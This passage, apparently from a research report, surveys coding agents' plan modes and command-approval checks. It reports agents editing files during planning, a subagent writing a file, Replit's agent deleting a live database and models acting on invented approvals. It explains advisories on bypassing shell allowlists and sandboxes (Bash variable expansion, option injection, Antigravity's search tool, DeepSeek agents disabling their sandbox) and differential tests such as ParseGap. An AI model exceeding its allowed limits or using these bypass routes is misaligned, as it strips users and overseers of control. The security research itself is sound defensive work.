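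By May 2026 staff were telling Pineiro that an update had fixed the editing problem, without saying which update. By June a reply in *Cursor ignores rules and policies* stated that plan mode blocks file changes in the harness until the user clicks Build, so that the model "literally can't start implementing even if it tries". This contradicts the February admission, unless Cursor had rebuilt the mode in between. A complaint from March, *Plan mode no longer updates plan files*, suggests that it had not done so by then. The agent refused to update its own plan file because it was in plan mode, but relented after the user argued with it for two or three prompts, which would not have worked against a block in the harness.

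Weak evidence suggests that the fix held. Of 30 threads about planning on Cursor's forum, dated from 27 September to 9 November 2026, none has a title that plainly mentions edits during planning, though a vague title such as "AI abnormal behavior, bugs" could cover such a report. The December user reported a full week of heavy use without a recurrence, but had written earlier that the problem used to happen constantly, stopped for a while and then returned.

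### Rates, causes and comparisons

The threads show that agents in several products changed files during planning. Cursor's staff regarded this as a fault, which rules out the explanation that users had misunderstood what the mode was for.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents act in plan mode, because nobody outside Cursor knows how many planning sessions passed without trouble, and few users post about those sessions. There are also fewer witnesses than threads, since one user posted three reports within two days that December and probably wrote several of the others. But some incidents go unreported because users miss the edits or find them too late to tell which mode was on.

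The causes are nearly as hard to establish. A Cursor engineer needs the request identifier to see which tools the agent called and in what order. Without it, a staff member wrote in the April thread, "it's guessing from the code". Cursor keeps no record of those calls when a user's privacy mode is on, and the most persistent complainant refused to switch it off. Many of the reports also include a diagnosis written by the agent, which had no access to Cursor's internal code. These diagnoses are useful evidence when they reproduce a system message, particularly if the same message appears in other threads, but their theories about faulty state machines are less reliable.

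The record also does not show that Cursor's plan mode was worse than its competitors'. Cursor runs a busy public forum with a bug-report template, and its staff reply to individual users, so its failures are unusually visible. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, models and settings in each product, and a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

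## Security advisories about approval checks and secure modes

A security advisory normally begins when a researcher finds an input that reliably gets past a check in a particular version and tells the vendor. Cursor's users, by contrast, could seldom reproduce a fault on request. Li counted 171 advisories about bypasses of shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that screens shell commands in a similar way.

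Li discusses command approval in general, but plan modes often depend on the same checks. For example, if Claude Code's check wrongly includes a command in the built-in read-only set, that command can also run without a prompt during planning.

### What the number 171 measures

Li counted CVE numbers and the identifiers GitHub assigns in its own advisory database, and removed duplicates. These identifiers do not always match flaws one to one. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight separate ways past Claude Code's check, all of which share a single CVE number. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found one flaw, GhostApproval, that bypassed approval in six coding assistants. That flaw could have produced six advisories or none, depending on how the six vendors classified it.

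Some faults are never counted because of how vendors handle them. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor took three days to fix a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it, then closed the report as "informative", a label bug-bounty programmes generally use for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities. According to Poireault (2026) in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, researchers at Pillar Security warned in October 2026 that OpenCode had patched a critical flaw without telling its users. Neither OpenCode nor Antigravity is among Li's ten agents anyway.

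Products can't be ranked by their number of advisories. OpenClaw has nearly twice as many as the ten mainstream agents together, which may mean that its approval check is worse, that more people have examined it, or that its maintainers publish more of what they fix. A typical entry, dated 26 September 2026 in the GCVE vulnerability database, describes line breaks that confused the allowlist check and hid further commands from it. Similar faults occur in the other products, and a vendor that publishes each one separately will look worse than one that fixes them quietly.

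The count is also a poor measure of attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), on a Roo Code flaw published in September 2025, reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". OffSeq's *CVE-2026-30307* records no evidence of attacks on another Roo Code flaw as of 15 November 2026, but warns that "a missing step is not evidence of safety". The warning is reasonable, because an attack that gets past an approval check triggers no prompt. Unless something visibly breaks, the victim would have to find the command in the session's history and recognise it as hostile.

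### Claude Code's read-only commands

RyotaK, an engineer at GMO Flatt Security, began investigating after Claude Code ran a command without asking for approval, in a session that was not set to bypass permissions. Claude Code was supposed to ask before running any command that was not on an allowlist. To reduce the number of prompts, Anthropic had put several commands on that list by default because they normally only read and print information.

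Many such commands can do more than that with certain options. Claude Code therefore checked each command against a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that required a known command name and the absence of certain dangerous options. In effect, each entry in Anthropic's allowlist contained a small denylist. If the text of the command passed this check, the harness ran it without asking for approval.

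Four of RyotaK's eight routes used options or instructions that the denylists had left out. A program for viewing or sorting text may have an obscure option that starts another program, and one editing program has its own small language that includes an instruction for running commands. In another case, the list included the dangerous option, but the check looked only for its full name, and Git, the version-control program, also accepts shortened option names.

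The remaining three routes worked because Claude Code and the program being run separated arguments differently, so text that the check treated as a harmless value became a command or a further option. The most general route did not depend on any particular program. Bash can assemble new text from variables after a check has finished, and can be made to execute it. The check treated the command as one that prints a message, but Bash ran whatever the attacker had hidden in the variables.

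Anthropic fixed all eight in version 1.0.93 and published its advisory, CVE-2025-66032, on 3 December 2025. The fix preceded the advisory by at least seven weeks, since the later version 2.0.14 came out on 10 October, and users with automatic updates already had it. In practice, a reliable attack required prompt injection, because according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, the attacker had to be able to place untrusted content in the model's context.

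Sources score the severity of this flaw differently. GitLab's copy of the advisory gives 8.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.8 under version 3 of the same scoring system and 8.7 under version 4. In version 3, judging that the attack needs no action from the victim is enough to raise this score from 8.8 to 9.8. That judgment could reasonably go either way when an agent reads a poisoned file while doing what its user asked.

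The fix introduced an allowlist of permitted options, and the harness now requires approval for any other option. The old design allowed options that Anthropic had not thought of to run without approval. RyotaK recommends allowlists for any software that executes commands, and this change removes the problem behind four of the eight routes.

More advisories followed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), published on 3 February 2026, describes an error in parsing a file-finding command that let untrusted commands run without the confirmation prompt. Version 2.0.72 fixed the error. Three days later Anthropic published two more advisories. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) describes how the check failed to validate text-editing commands joined in a pipeline, which let attackers bypass the restrictions on writing files. GitLab lists every version before 2.0.55 as affected. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh*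 (2026) describes how the check did not properly account for a change of directory, so a command could write into a protected folder.

An allowlist can also be unsafe without any parsing error. An earlier advisory, from August 2025, attributes a vulnerability to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" (GitLab, 2025). Anthropic had approved commands that could do more than it intended. Together, they could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation.

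### Antigravity's Secure Mode

Secure Mode was the strictest setting in Google's Antigravity. It was meant to go beyond approval prompts by limiting network access, preventing writes outside the working directory and running every command in a sandbox. A user worried about prompt injection would have had good reason to choose it.

Antigravity also gave the model a built-in tool for finding files by name. The model supplied a search pattern, and the tool passed it to a separate search program. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Antigravity did not check that the input was a pattern. The search program could therefore interpret it as one of its own options, including one that runs another program on the files it finds. The agent was allowed to create files in the project, so an attacker could have it write a script and then run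 that script through a file search.

Secure Mode didn't stop this because its limits applied to shell commands. Antigravity classed the search as a native tool and executed it before evaluating those limits, so an arbitrary script ran outside the sandbox. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, confirmed the flaw with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. The demonstration opened a calculator, a common harmless way to prove that someone else's code has run. It used a direct instruction to the agent, but Lisichkin writes that hidden comments in a downloaded source file would have the same effect.

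According to Pillar's timeline, the report reached Google on 7 January 2026, although CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* gives 6 January. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published its account on 20 April. The Hacker News calls the setting Strict Mode but describes the same three protections and the same flaw.

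Google's fix took about seven weeks, and Pillar's account does not describe what changed in the code. Lisichkin attributes the flaw to missing validation and the lack of a separator marking where the search program's options end. Fixing either would secure this tool but would not change the order in which Antigravity applied its limits, so any other native tool that passes text to an outside program would need its own fix. Lisichkin therefore argues for isolating execution rather than sanitizing inputs one by one.

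A sandbox also fails if the agent can switch it off. *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that text from an attacker could get agents running on DeepSeek's harness to disable their sandbox without the user's approval. DeepSeek fixed the flaw. Neither attack had to defeat the sandbox's file rules, so those rules may have been sound in both products.

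### The October 2026 advisories

Between 13 and 16 October 2026, five advisories appeared about coding agents and a toolkit for building agents. In *Coding-Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) sees the same pattern in all five: when the software decides whether it may act without asking, it checks something other than what eventually runs.

| Product | What went wrong | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The check missed a command hidden in a variable | 8.8 | 2.25.4, released 12 September |
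| Roo Code | The check altered a command before judging it | 8.8 | None |
| Junie CLI (JetBrains) | An untrusted project's configuration could start code | 7.8 | 26.8.3 |
| ZCode (Z.ai) | The agent connected to a project's tool servers without asking | 7.8 | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | The toolkit passed on an unchecked session ID | Critical | 0.2.121, released 17 July |

Mistral Vibe let users approve certain commands in advance, and it parsed each command to check it against the approved list. In CVE-2026-109429, the parser found only a harmless, permitted command because the rest was stored in a variable as ordinary quoted text. Bash expanded the variable at run time and executed the contents. The attack uses the same Bash feature as the most general of RyotaK's eight routes, which Anthropic had fixed about a year earlier and RyotaK had publicly explained in January.

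Roo Code's flaw, CVE-2026-110202, was in how its approval check handled output redirections. The check removed them from a command before comparing it with the allowlist, but its pattern for recognising them was slightly wrong, so what remained looked like a permitted command. Bash ran the original text, which was a different command. The flaw affected only users who had turned on automatic approval. For them, the instruction to run such a command could come from a file in the project they had opened.

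Nobody will fix the flaw, because Roo Code's developers archived the repository on 16 May 2026, the day after releasing version 3.54.0. The flaw affects every version, and people can still install and use the extension. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), when someone reported an earlier batch of problems, the developers answered that Roo Code was "a project we no longer support" and that they did not encourage anyone to use it. Cornelißen advises moving to a maintained tool and mentions Roo Code's ancestor, Cline, and its descendant, Kilo Code.

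Researchers have continued to examine Roo Code since it was abandoned. *CVE-2026-63108*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for another approval bypass, is labelled "Unsupported When Assigned". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) dates it to 20 July, two months after the last release. Such advisories add to Roo Code's total but don't show how its developers would have responded. They are still useful to anyone who has the extension installed, since the only remedy is to remove it or turn off automatic approval.

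Cornelißen notes that Junie CLI and ZCode did not prompt for approval, so there was no check to bypass. The toolkit's flaw resembles Antigravity's in that one program accepted a value from outside and another treated it as an option. In the toolkit, that value was the identifier of a session to resume, and the flaw affected only applications that accepted such identifiers from untrusted users.

Mistral published its advisory a month after its fix, and Anthropic published its advisory for the toolkit three months after the fix. Such a delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details. It is less helpful to people who update by hand, because they have no particular reason to install the new version quickly.

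### The GuardFall survey

Each advisory covers one product, whereas *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) examined how eleven open-source agents screen commands. For each agent, the researchers found the screening code, tested it against a set of well-known shell tricks, and then attempted a live attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. Ten of the eleven agents were exploitable.

Only five of the ten agents had a check that the tricks defeated. Hermes, OpenCode and Goose compared patterns with the raw text of a command and missed nearly all of the tricks. Roo Code's check and Cline's optional one split the command into words first, which stopped most of them. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no such check by default and relied on the user to approve commands. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a disposable container, which protected the user's machine unless someone chose the documented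 option to work without it.

The attacks worked only if the model complied. It refused plain requests to delete things but accepted the same command when it appeared to be part of a routine build. The user also had to have enabled automatic execution or run the agent without the container. Both are common in unattended use, but "ten of eleven" does not mean that anyone could attack ten agents in their default settings.

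Continue was the exception: in its default mode, it blocked or asked the user about all 24 attempts in the live test. Its check splits a command into words roughly as Bash would, looks inside nested commands, and asks the user whenever a variable makes the outcome uncertain. When the command-line version was set to run automatically, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that setting approves commands that the check would otherwise ask about. According to Li, the maintainers had archived Continue as well by late November 2026.

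### Can a list secure a shell command?

Ben Simon concludes that adding more forbidden patterns would close none of these gaps. The check compares those patterns with the command's text, but the shell changes that text before starting the program by removing quotation marks, filling in variables, running nested commands and splitting the result into words. To reproduce these steps exactly, the check would have to be a shell itself, and it would need values that may not exist until the command is running.

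Better parsing helps with that problem, but a denylist can still miss an unlisted command that has the same effect as a blocked one. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) isolates this second problem by assuming that every denylist matches its commands flawlessly. It defines an operation by the state in which it leaves the computer. If a list blocks one command that prints a secret file, and an unlisted command also prints it, the list has failed to block the operation. For 1,709 denylists published on GitHub, containing 13,332 rules in total, Chen and Lin had a language model propose alternatives to blocked commands, ran them in a sandbox and compared the effects.

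Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists left open at least one way of doing something they otherwise blocked. Completing a list would require adding an average of 217 commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that users' own allow rules may not silently approve. Even that list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

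The percentages depend on Chen and Lin's guess about what each list was meant to do, which they infer from what it blocks. Somebody who forbids one command for reading files may only have wanted the agent to use a different tool. The average of 217 is harder to dismiss, because a person who does want to protect a file with a denylist is very unlikely to think of that many commands, and the next software installation may add another.

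An allowlist avoids this, since any command its author forgot triggers an approval prompt. But the author may not know everything an allowed program does. Roo Code's default list once included a command that installs packages, and the check read that command correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-58374* (2025), the command also runs scripts supplied by the project, so a hostile project could execute its own code with automatic approval on.

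A list of complete approved commands, matched character by character and containing no variables, would leave the shell nothing to reinterpret, so the claim that no list can work is too strong if taken literally. But such a list would be so short that the agent would have to ask about almost everything, and it would not account for surrounding files that change what a command does. A harmless Git command, for example, can have a different effect in a different folder. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in which the Git settings inside a received project caused seven agents to run an attacker's commands. Four were unpatched when the article appeared.

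The vendors' fixes fit a more modest version of the argument, that a repair closes the reported route but leaves others of the same kind open. Anthropic's allowlist of options dealt with overlooked options, but the February 2026 advisories then reported flaws caused by errors in parsing and validation. Roo Code's developers corrected how their check handled variable expansion in version 3.26.0, and the advisory appeared in September 2025, but the flaw published in July 2026 also involved variable expansion. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classifies another flaw as "Interpretation Conflict", the standard category for two programs that read the same input differently. Li found that a later version of Mistral Vibe had special rules for 15 individual programs but still allowed some harmful uses of ordinary inspection commands.

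The published record shows that three vendors changed their checks and that researchers later found new ways around them. It overrepresents fixes that failed, because a fix that holds produces no further advisory, and it doesn't show how many attacks Anthropic's new allowlist has stopped.

Continue responded by asking the user whenever the check was inconclusive, which led to frequent prompts. Ben Simon reports that even a reference to the user's home directory triggered one, and that such prompts drive people to automatic approval. Li instead proposes removing the shell's second interpretation of the command. In Li's design, the harness parses a command once and starts the approved programs itself, without a shell. The harness still uses a list of permitted programs and options, but applies it to the same parsed command that it executes.

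*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that checks what a command would do rather than how it is worded. The gate works out which operation the command would perform and which files it would reach, following links to their real destinations, and marks constructions it cannot resolve as undecidable. Of 65 test commands, 25 had harmful effects without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless ones. The tests were small and were run by the gate's own designer. Jing notes that the gate does not detect effects outside the file system or carry information from one statement to the next. The second limitation resembles the failure in Claude Code when a command changed directory before writing a file.

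## How vendors changed their modes

A patch usually fixes one check without changing the mode's design. Replit, Anthropic and Cursor also made larger changes to what a mode allows or who decides what is allowed, though not all of these changes made the modes stricter.

### Replit's planning mode

Replit announced two protections after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, and one of them was ready within days. Until then, an app on Replit used one database for both development and live customer data. Masad said the company had started separating the two "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Sawers dates the feature's arrival to Monday 21 July. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a beta that gave developers a development database by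 default, where they could test changes without touching live data.

The planning mode that Masad promised at the same time arrived about seven weeks later. Replit (2025) described it in the changelog for 5 September as a way to ask questions, brainstorm and draw up a to-do list for the agent to carry out later in build mode. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, explains that the user picks the mode from a menu beside the chat box. The agent can then inspect the project, search documentation and propose a feature, and it begins work when the user presses "Start Building". Some users had already improvised something similar. One found that asking for the plan as a text file almost always kept the agent from changing anything else.

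It is unclear how Replit enforces the mode. Sawers writes that it disables the agent's ability to change code, which suggests a block in the harness. Replit does not promise a block in its changelog entry, where it describes the mode as a new way to chat with the agent. In the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user asked the agent to explain the mode and concluded that the documentation did not fully guarantee that the agent wouldn't change code. This is weak evidence, because the user relied on the agent's paraphrase of the documentation.

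Database separation protects better than plan mode against the loss Lemkin suffered, because it also applies while the agent is building and users don't have to remember to turn it on. Plan mode also protects the code, but only until the user presses the button to start building.

### From a reminder to a block in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced plan mode in Claude Code version 1.0.16. In July 2025, Sawers described it as giving the agent read-only and research functions, such as viewing files, searching and managing tasks. This fits the August 2025 bug report, which suggested that plan mode had an early block that Anthropic later removed. But Sawers may only have been describing what the mode was for.

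Claude Code's source code from March 2026 contained no block on edits in plan mode, so Anthropic must have added the current block later. By September, Anthropic had documented that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The harness can also now distinguish the agent's plan from other files. According to Anthropic, it restricts writes inside Claude Code's configuration folder, except to the current session's plan files.

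Anthropic fixed plan mode's handling of shell commands separately, in Claude Code version 2.1.212, released on 16 July 2026. Before then, plan mode could run some commands that changed files without asking for approval, according to *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). In programs built on Anthropic's toolkit, these commands also skipped the function that approves or refuses tool calls. Ishikawa gives two examples, a command that creates files and one that deletes them. Claude Code runs both without a prompt in its accept-edits mode, so plan mode may have been applying that mode's rules by mistake, although the release summary gives no cause.

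From version 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, Claude Code prompted the user about every shell command in plan mode outside the built-in read-only set, except in sessions where bypass permissions were available. This was the strictest documented rule for such commands, and it lasted six days before Anthropic reversed it for users with auto mode (Anthropic, 2026, changelog for 22 July). Auto mode's reviewing model then judged any command that the harness could not prove was read-only.

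Anthropic's entry gives no reason for the reversal, but the number of approval prompts is a likely one. Many useful commands are harmless but cannot be proven so. A test run, for example, executes whatever code the project contains. Under the July rule, users had to approve each of these commands, and Ben Simon's account of Continue suggests that users in that position soon turn to automatic approval. Since the reversal, a model reviews these commands instead of the user. If it wrongly approves one, the command runs during planning and the user has no chance to refuse it.

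Users without auto mode kept the July rule, but their number is shrinking. On 11 July, Anthropic dropped the opt-in requirement for auto mode on three cloud providers. In August, it began making auto mode the starting mode on most paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified this partly by the company's own tests, in which the reviewing model caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Users can still start in plan mode or switch to it, but the reviewing model then handles the commands unless they have turned that setting off.

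The built-in set of read-only commands also keeps changing. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped prompting for read-only commands that contain wildcards, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In July and November, it began requiring approval for unusual options of two programs that inspect files or locate other programs. Plan mode relies on the same set, so even these small patches change what can run without review during planning.

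### What the current rules leave open

Anthropic's November 2026 rules for planning depend on whether the session has bypass permissions, uses a reviewing model, or only prompts the user.

**Bypass permissions.** A user can lose plan mode's blocks by making bypass available, without turning it on. Anthropic counts bypass as available even if a Claude Code startup option has only added it to the modes that the user can switch to. In such a session, Claude Code still prompts for approval before any action that matches one of the user's ask rules, and before a deletion that it detects is aimed at a critical location such as the home directory. Deny rules also still apply, so someone who wants bypass for later work could deny edits to particular folders, but that rule would remain in force after planning ended.

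The documented exception has become narrower. In September, Anthropic described it as covering every session with bypass available. In November, Anthropic described it as covering only interactive terminal sessions and said that plan mode keeps its blocks in unattended runs, in programs built on its toolkit and in the VS Code chat panel. Anthropic either changed the software or corrected an imprecise description.

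Anthropic publishes lists of what the reviewing model blocks and allows by default. The lists were written for auto mode, where the agent is supposed to make changes, and Anthropic gives no separate list for planning. The model blocks irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so it should stop a command that deletes an old configuration file. But it allows "local file operations in your working directory". That seems to include a shell command that rewrites a line of source code, although plan mode promises to prevent such edits.

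The reviewing model may still refuse the command, since it is also supposed to block anything that goes beyond the user's request. It treats limits that the user states in the conversation, such as "don't change any files yet", as reasons to block. Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost in long sessions, because the model rereads the conversation at each check and Claude Code may have shortened it and dropped the message that stated the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

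According to Anthropic's November documentation, the reviewing model no longer decides by default whether to allow deletions of critical locations, either in auto mode or during planning. In a change recorded in the changelog on 22 July 2026, the model had taken over several checks that used to open permission prompts in auto mode, including the one for dangerous deletions. It was still approving or blocking deletions of critical locations in September. In auto mode, a terminal user now gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion, and an unattended agent can continue with other work.

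During planning, the user still sees prompts even after setting the sandbox to run commands without asking. This makes sense because the sandbox normally leaves the project folder writable.

A setting added on 6 November 2026 makes Claude Code refuse any tool call that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt. If a user combines it with plan mode, turns off the model's review during planning and does not make bypass available, Claude Code should refuse commands outside the read-only set. This would resemble Codex's read-only mode with approvals turned off, except that the operating system enforces Codex's limit, while Claude Code's would still depend on its command check recognising which commands are read-only.

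Approving a plan can now also mean giving up later prompts. Where auto mode is available, the first approval option starts the work in that mode, so the user may see few further prompts. If the user started the session with bypass enabled, that option switches to bypass instead. The user can still choose to approve each edit by hand.

### Subagents, resumed sessions and false approvals

Some of Anthropic's other changes address problems like those Cursor's users reported: subagents with the wrong restrictions, sessions that leave plan mode by themselves, and messages that the model wrongly treats as consent.

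Version 2.1.212 of Claude Code changed how subagents get their permission mode. The tool that starts a subagent used to accept a setting for this. Claude Code now ignores the setting, and the subagent inherits its parent's mode by default. This should prevent the problem reported in August 2025, when a subagent wrote a file while the main agent was planning. In June 2026, Anthropic had already changed what happens when a background subagent needs permission. Claude Code used to refuse the action, as Barbaste and colleagues found in the March source, but it now asks the user in the main session. This lets the subagent get more done, but the user can now mistakenly approve an action that Claude Code would previously have refused.

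Resuming a session could also cancel the restriction. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) describes a fault, fixed on 25 August, in which some sessions that ended in plan mode resumed in another mode. This happened in the VS Code extension and in certain unattended runs, if the user had not set a permission mode. The agent could then start editing under the other mode's rules, even if the plan was unfinished.

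The displayed mode was also sometimes wrong. Before version 2.1.202, when a user controlled a local session remotely, the web and mobile apps could show a different permission mode from the one in force. Anthropic states that only the label was affected and that permission prompts followed the real mode. Cursor users had seen a similar mismatch between the Plan indicator and the reminders the model received.

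Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has included a statement in background task notifications that no human input has occurred, so that the model does not act on an approval it has made up. Because this changes only the text the model reads, it may make the mistake rarer but cannot block the resulting action when the mistake still happens.

Since version 2.1.160, in June 2026, Claude Code has also asked, in nearly every mode, before writing to files that can cause code to run later, such as shell startup files and the settings of build tools. Anthropic (2026) originally exempted only bypass mode. In its September documentation, it added an exemption for plan-mode sessions with bypass available, which left such files less protected in those sessions than in accept-edits mode, where the agent may otherwise edit the project freely. At the end of October, Anthropic added an optional setting that stops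 the built-in editing tools from writing outside the working directories in any mode. It does not cover shell commands, which need a sandbox for the same limit.

### Current designs compared

Cursor seems to have moved from a reminder to a block at about the same time as Anthropic. The evidence is a forum reply from Cursor staff, which is less dependable than a maintained manual.

xAI documents a similar block for its coding agent in *Plan Mode*. Until the user approves the plan, the agent may edit only the session's plan file, and the harness rejects other edits. The user still has to review the plan in the mode that approves everything automatically. xAI thus keeps a permissive setting for later work from skipping the planning step.

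Antigravity's Secure Mode has a different purpose, as it was meant to confine a working agent to the project. Even if it had worked perfectly, the agent could have deleted an old configuration file there. Google cannot have created Secure Mode in response to the file-search flaw that Pillar Security reported in January 2026, because Pillar's researcher demonstrated the flaw with Secure Mode on.

Vendors' documentation describes how they intend a mode to behave, which can differ from how it behaves when tested. Before version 2.1.212, for example, Anthropic's plan mode could change files without asking, though Anthropic never intended that. The behavior listed in the table may also differ from what tests would show. The Antigravity row relies on Pillar's description, and some other rows rely on researchers' reading of the source code.

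| Product and mode | As of | Promise | Where the restriction sits | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan mode | Nov 2026 | No edits to source files until the user approves a plan | Harness check, with a reviewing model or the user deciding on doubtful commands | Blocks are off in interactive terminal sessions with bypass available |
| xAI's agent, plan mode | Undated | No edits until the user approves a plan | Harness check | The session's plan file |
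| Cursor, plan mode | Jun 2026 | No file changes until the user clicks Build | Harness check, according to staff | None given |
| Cursor, Ask mode | Sep 2025 | Answers without edits | Harness offers only search tools | None given |
| Codex CLI, read-only mode | 2026 | No edits or commands without approval | OS sandbox and approval policy | The user can approve an action; outside tool servers need their own limits |
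| Codex CLI, plan setting | Version 0.144.1 | A plan before the work | Text only, unless the user also restricts the sandbox | Not applicable |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | Jul 2026 | Only tools that read | Harness refuses other calls | Users can add policies |
| OpenCode, plan mode | Version 1.14.20 | No edits | Harness rule for editing tools; text and permission rules for the shell | Plan files |
| Antigravity, Secure Mode | Early 2026 | No writes outside the project; limited network access | OS sandbox for shell commands | A built-in search tool ran outside it until a fix in February |
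| Replit, Plan mode | Oct 2025 | No changes to code or data | Not stated | None given |

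## Tests that compare approved commands with what runs

An advisory covers a flaw already found, usually in one product. ParseGap (Li, November 2026) searches more systematically by submitting the same commands to the approval checks of eight coding agents and running each command in a real shell to see what it does. The eight are Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, which probably explains why Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity are missing. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the plan modes that drew most of the complaints.

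### How the test works

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree about it and looks for cases where they don't. Here the programs are an agent's command check and Bash. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith explain that disagreements between parsers are hard to detect because it is difficult to separate a parser from the complex code around it and to prove two parsers equivalent. Each component may also look free of bugs on its own.

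For each command, ParseGap goes through four steps:

1. It passes the text to the vendor's own check, unmodified, and records whether the check allows the command, asks the user or refuses.
2. Separately, Bash runs the same text in an isolated container with no network connection and a freshly reset project folder.
3. Monitors record which programs start and which files have changed afterwards, both in the project and in two watched locations outside it.
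4. ParseGap compares these effects with a reference policy. An approved command with a forbidden effect is a violation.

The main reference policy describes read-only work. It permits 18 inspection programs, six Git subcommands that only read, and restricted uses of two more programs. It forbids making any lasting change to a file or launching any program not on the list. Li wrote this policy into each product's settings as closely as the product allowed, since a check might otherwise fail only because it had not been configured to forbid the action.

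### The formal definition

A command string $s$ runs in a state $\sigma$, which consists of the project folder, the files outside it and the environment variables. $\mathrm{Eff}(s,\sigma)$ is the set of effects of running $s$ in Bash with no sandbox. These effects are the programs that start and the lasting changes to monitored files. A policy $\Pi$ classifies each effect as permitted or prohibited.

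Li calls an agent's command check a gate, $G$. The gate parses the string and applies its rules to the result:

$$\delta_G(s) = \mathrm{rules}_G(\mathrm{parse}_G(s)) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}$$

If the decision is "allow", the gate passes the original string $s$ to the shell and discards its own parsed version. It may also choose which sandbox, if any, the command runs in.

A string $s$ is *active* if $\mathrm{Eff}(s,\sigma)$ contains an effect that $\Pi$ prohibits. A violation occurs exactly when the gate allows an active string ($\delta_G(s) = \text{allow}$).

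Automatic mutation of attack strings can easily produce strings that have no forbidden effect when run. Requiring $s$ to be active excludes these strings, which would distort a check's results because approving one would count as a violation and refusing one would count as a success. Of the 4,546 strings in Li's six attack sets, 372 had no forbidden effect when Bash ran them, which left 4,174.

Asking the user never counts as a violation, even if most users would say yes, so a gate that asked about everything would get a perfect security score. To correct for this, Li also measured how often each check interrupted harmless commands.

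### Where approval and execution part

Li sorts violations by the point at which the approved action and the executed one diverge.

A check can miss a command if it parses text differently from Bash. For example, the check might read some text as a single command that prints a message, while Bash splits it into two commands, the second of which creates a file. The check would then approve the text without evaluating the second command. ParseGap found a fault of this kind in an open-source parser that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use. The parser treated a second command as part of the first one's arguments, so Gemini CLI did not apply its explicit deny rules to the second command, and Mistral Vibe did not apply its denylist or its special rules for 15 programs.

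A check that parses a command exactly as Bash does can still approve a write if it ignores what the program's arguments mean. For example, a program for inspecting text may also accept the name of an output file. The check approves the command because the program is on its list of allowed programs, and the program then overwrites that file.

The same write would fail in a read-only sandbox, but it succeeds if approval causes the harness to run the command outside the sandbox the user configured. Li's definition requires that the prohibited effect occur under the confinement the gate selected and that the user's configured sandbox would have prevented it.

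One command can cross two of these boundaries, as the overwritten file does in the last two examples.

Some faults fit none of these categories. Qwen Code's check correctly detected when one command contained another and flagged it for the user's approval, but a later step let the user's allow rule for the outer command override that decision. Li attributes Qwen Code's approval of 43.3% of one set of 968 attacks to this fault.

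### Results for the eight checks

After merging variants of the same fault, Li lists 17 root causes. Seven are parsing errors, five concern arguments, environment variables or redirected output, one is Qwen Code's overridden decision, and two involve Codex's sandbox and its classifier of dangerous commands. The other two are permissive defaults that the vendors document, which leaves 15 defects.

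The table gives the results under the read-only policy. The advisory attacks come from published advisories, and Li ran all of them against every product. The argument cases come from program manuals and use only programs that the policy permits. The last row shows ShellPlan, Li's alternative.

| Check | Advisory attacks allowed (of 33) | Argument cases allowed (of 55) | Harmless reads interrupted (of 161) | Commands that were not read-only allowed (of 316) |
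|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 17 | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Cline | 21 | 44 | 0 | 219 |
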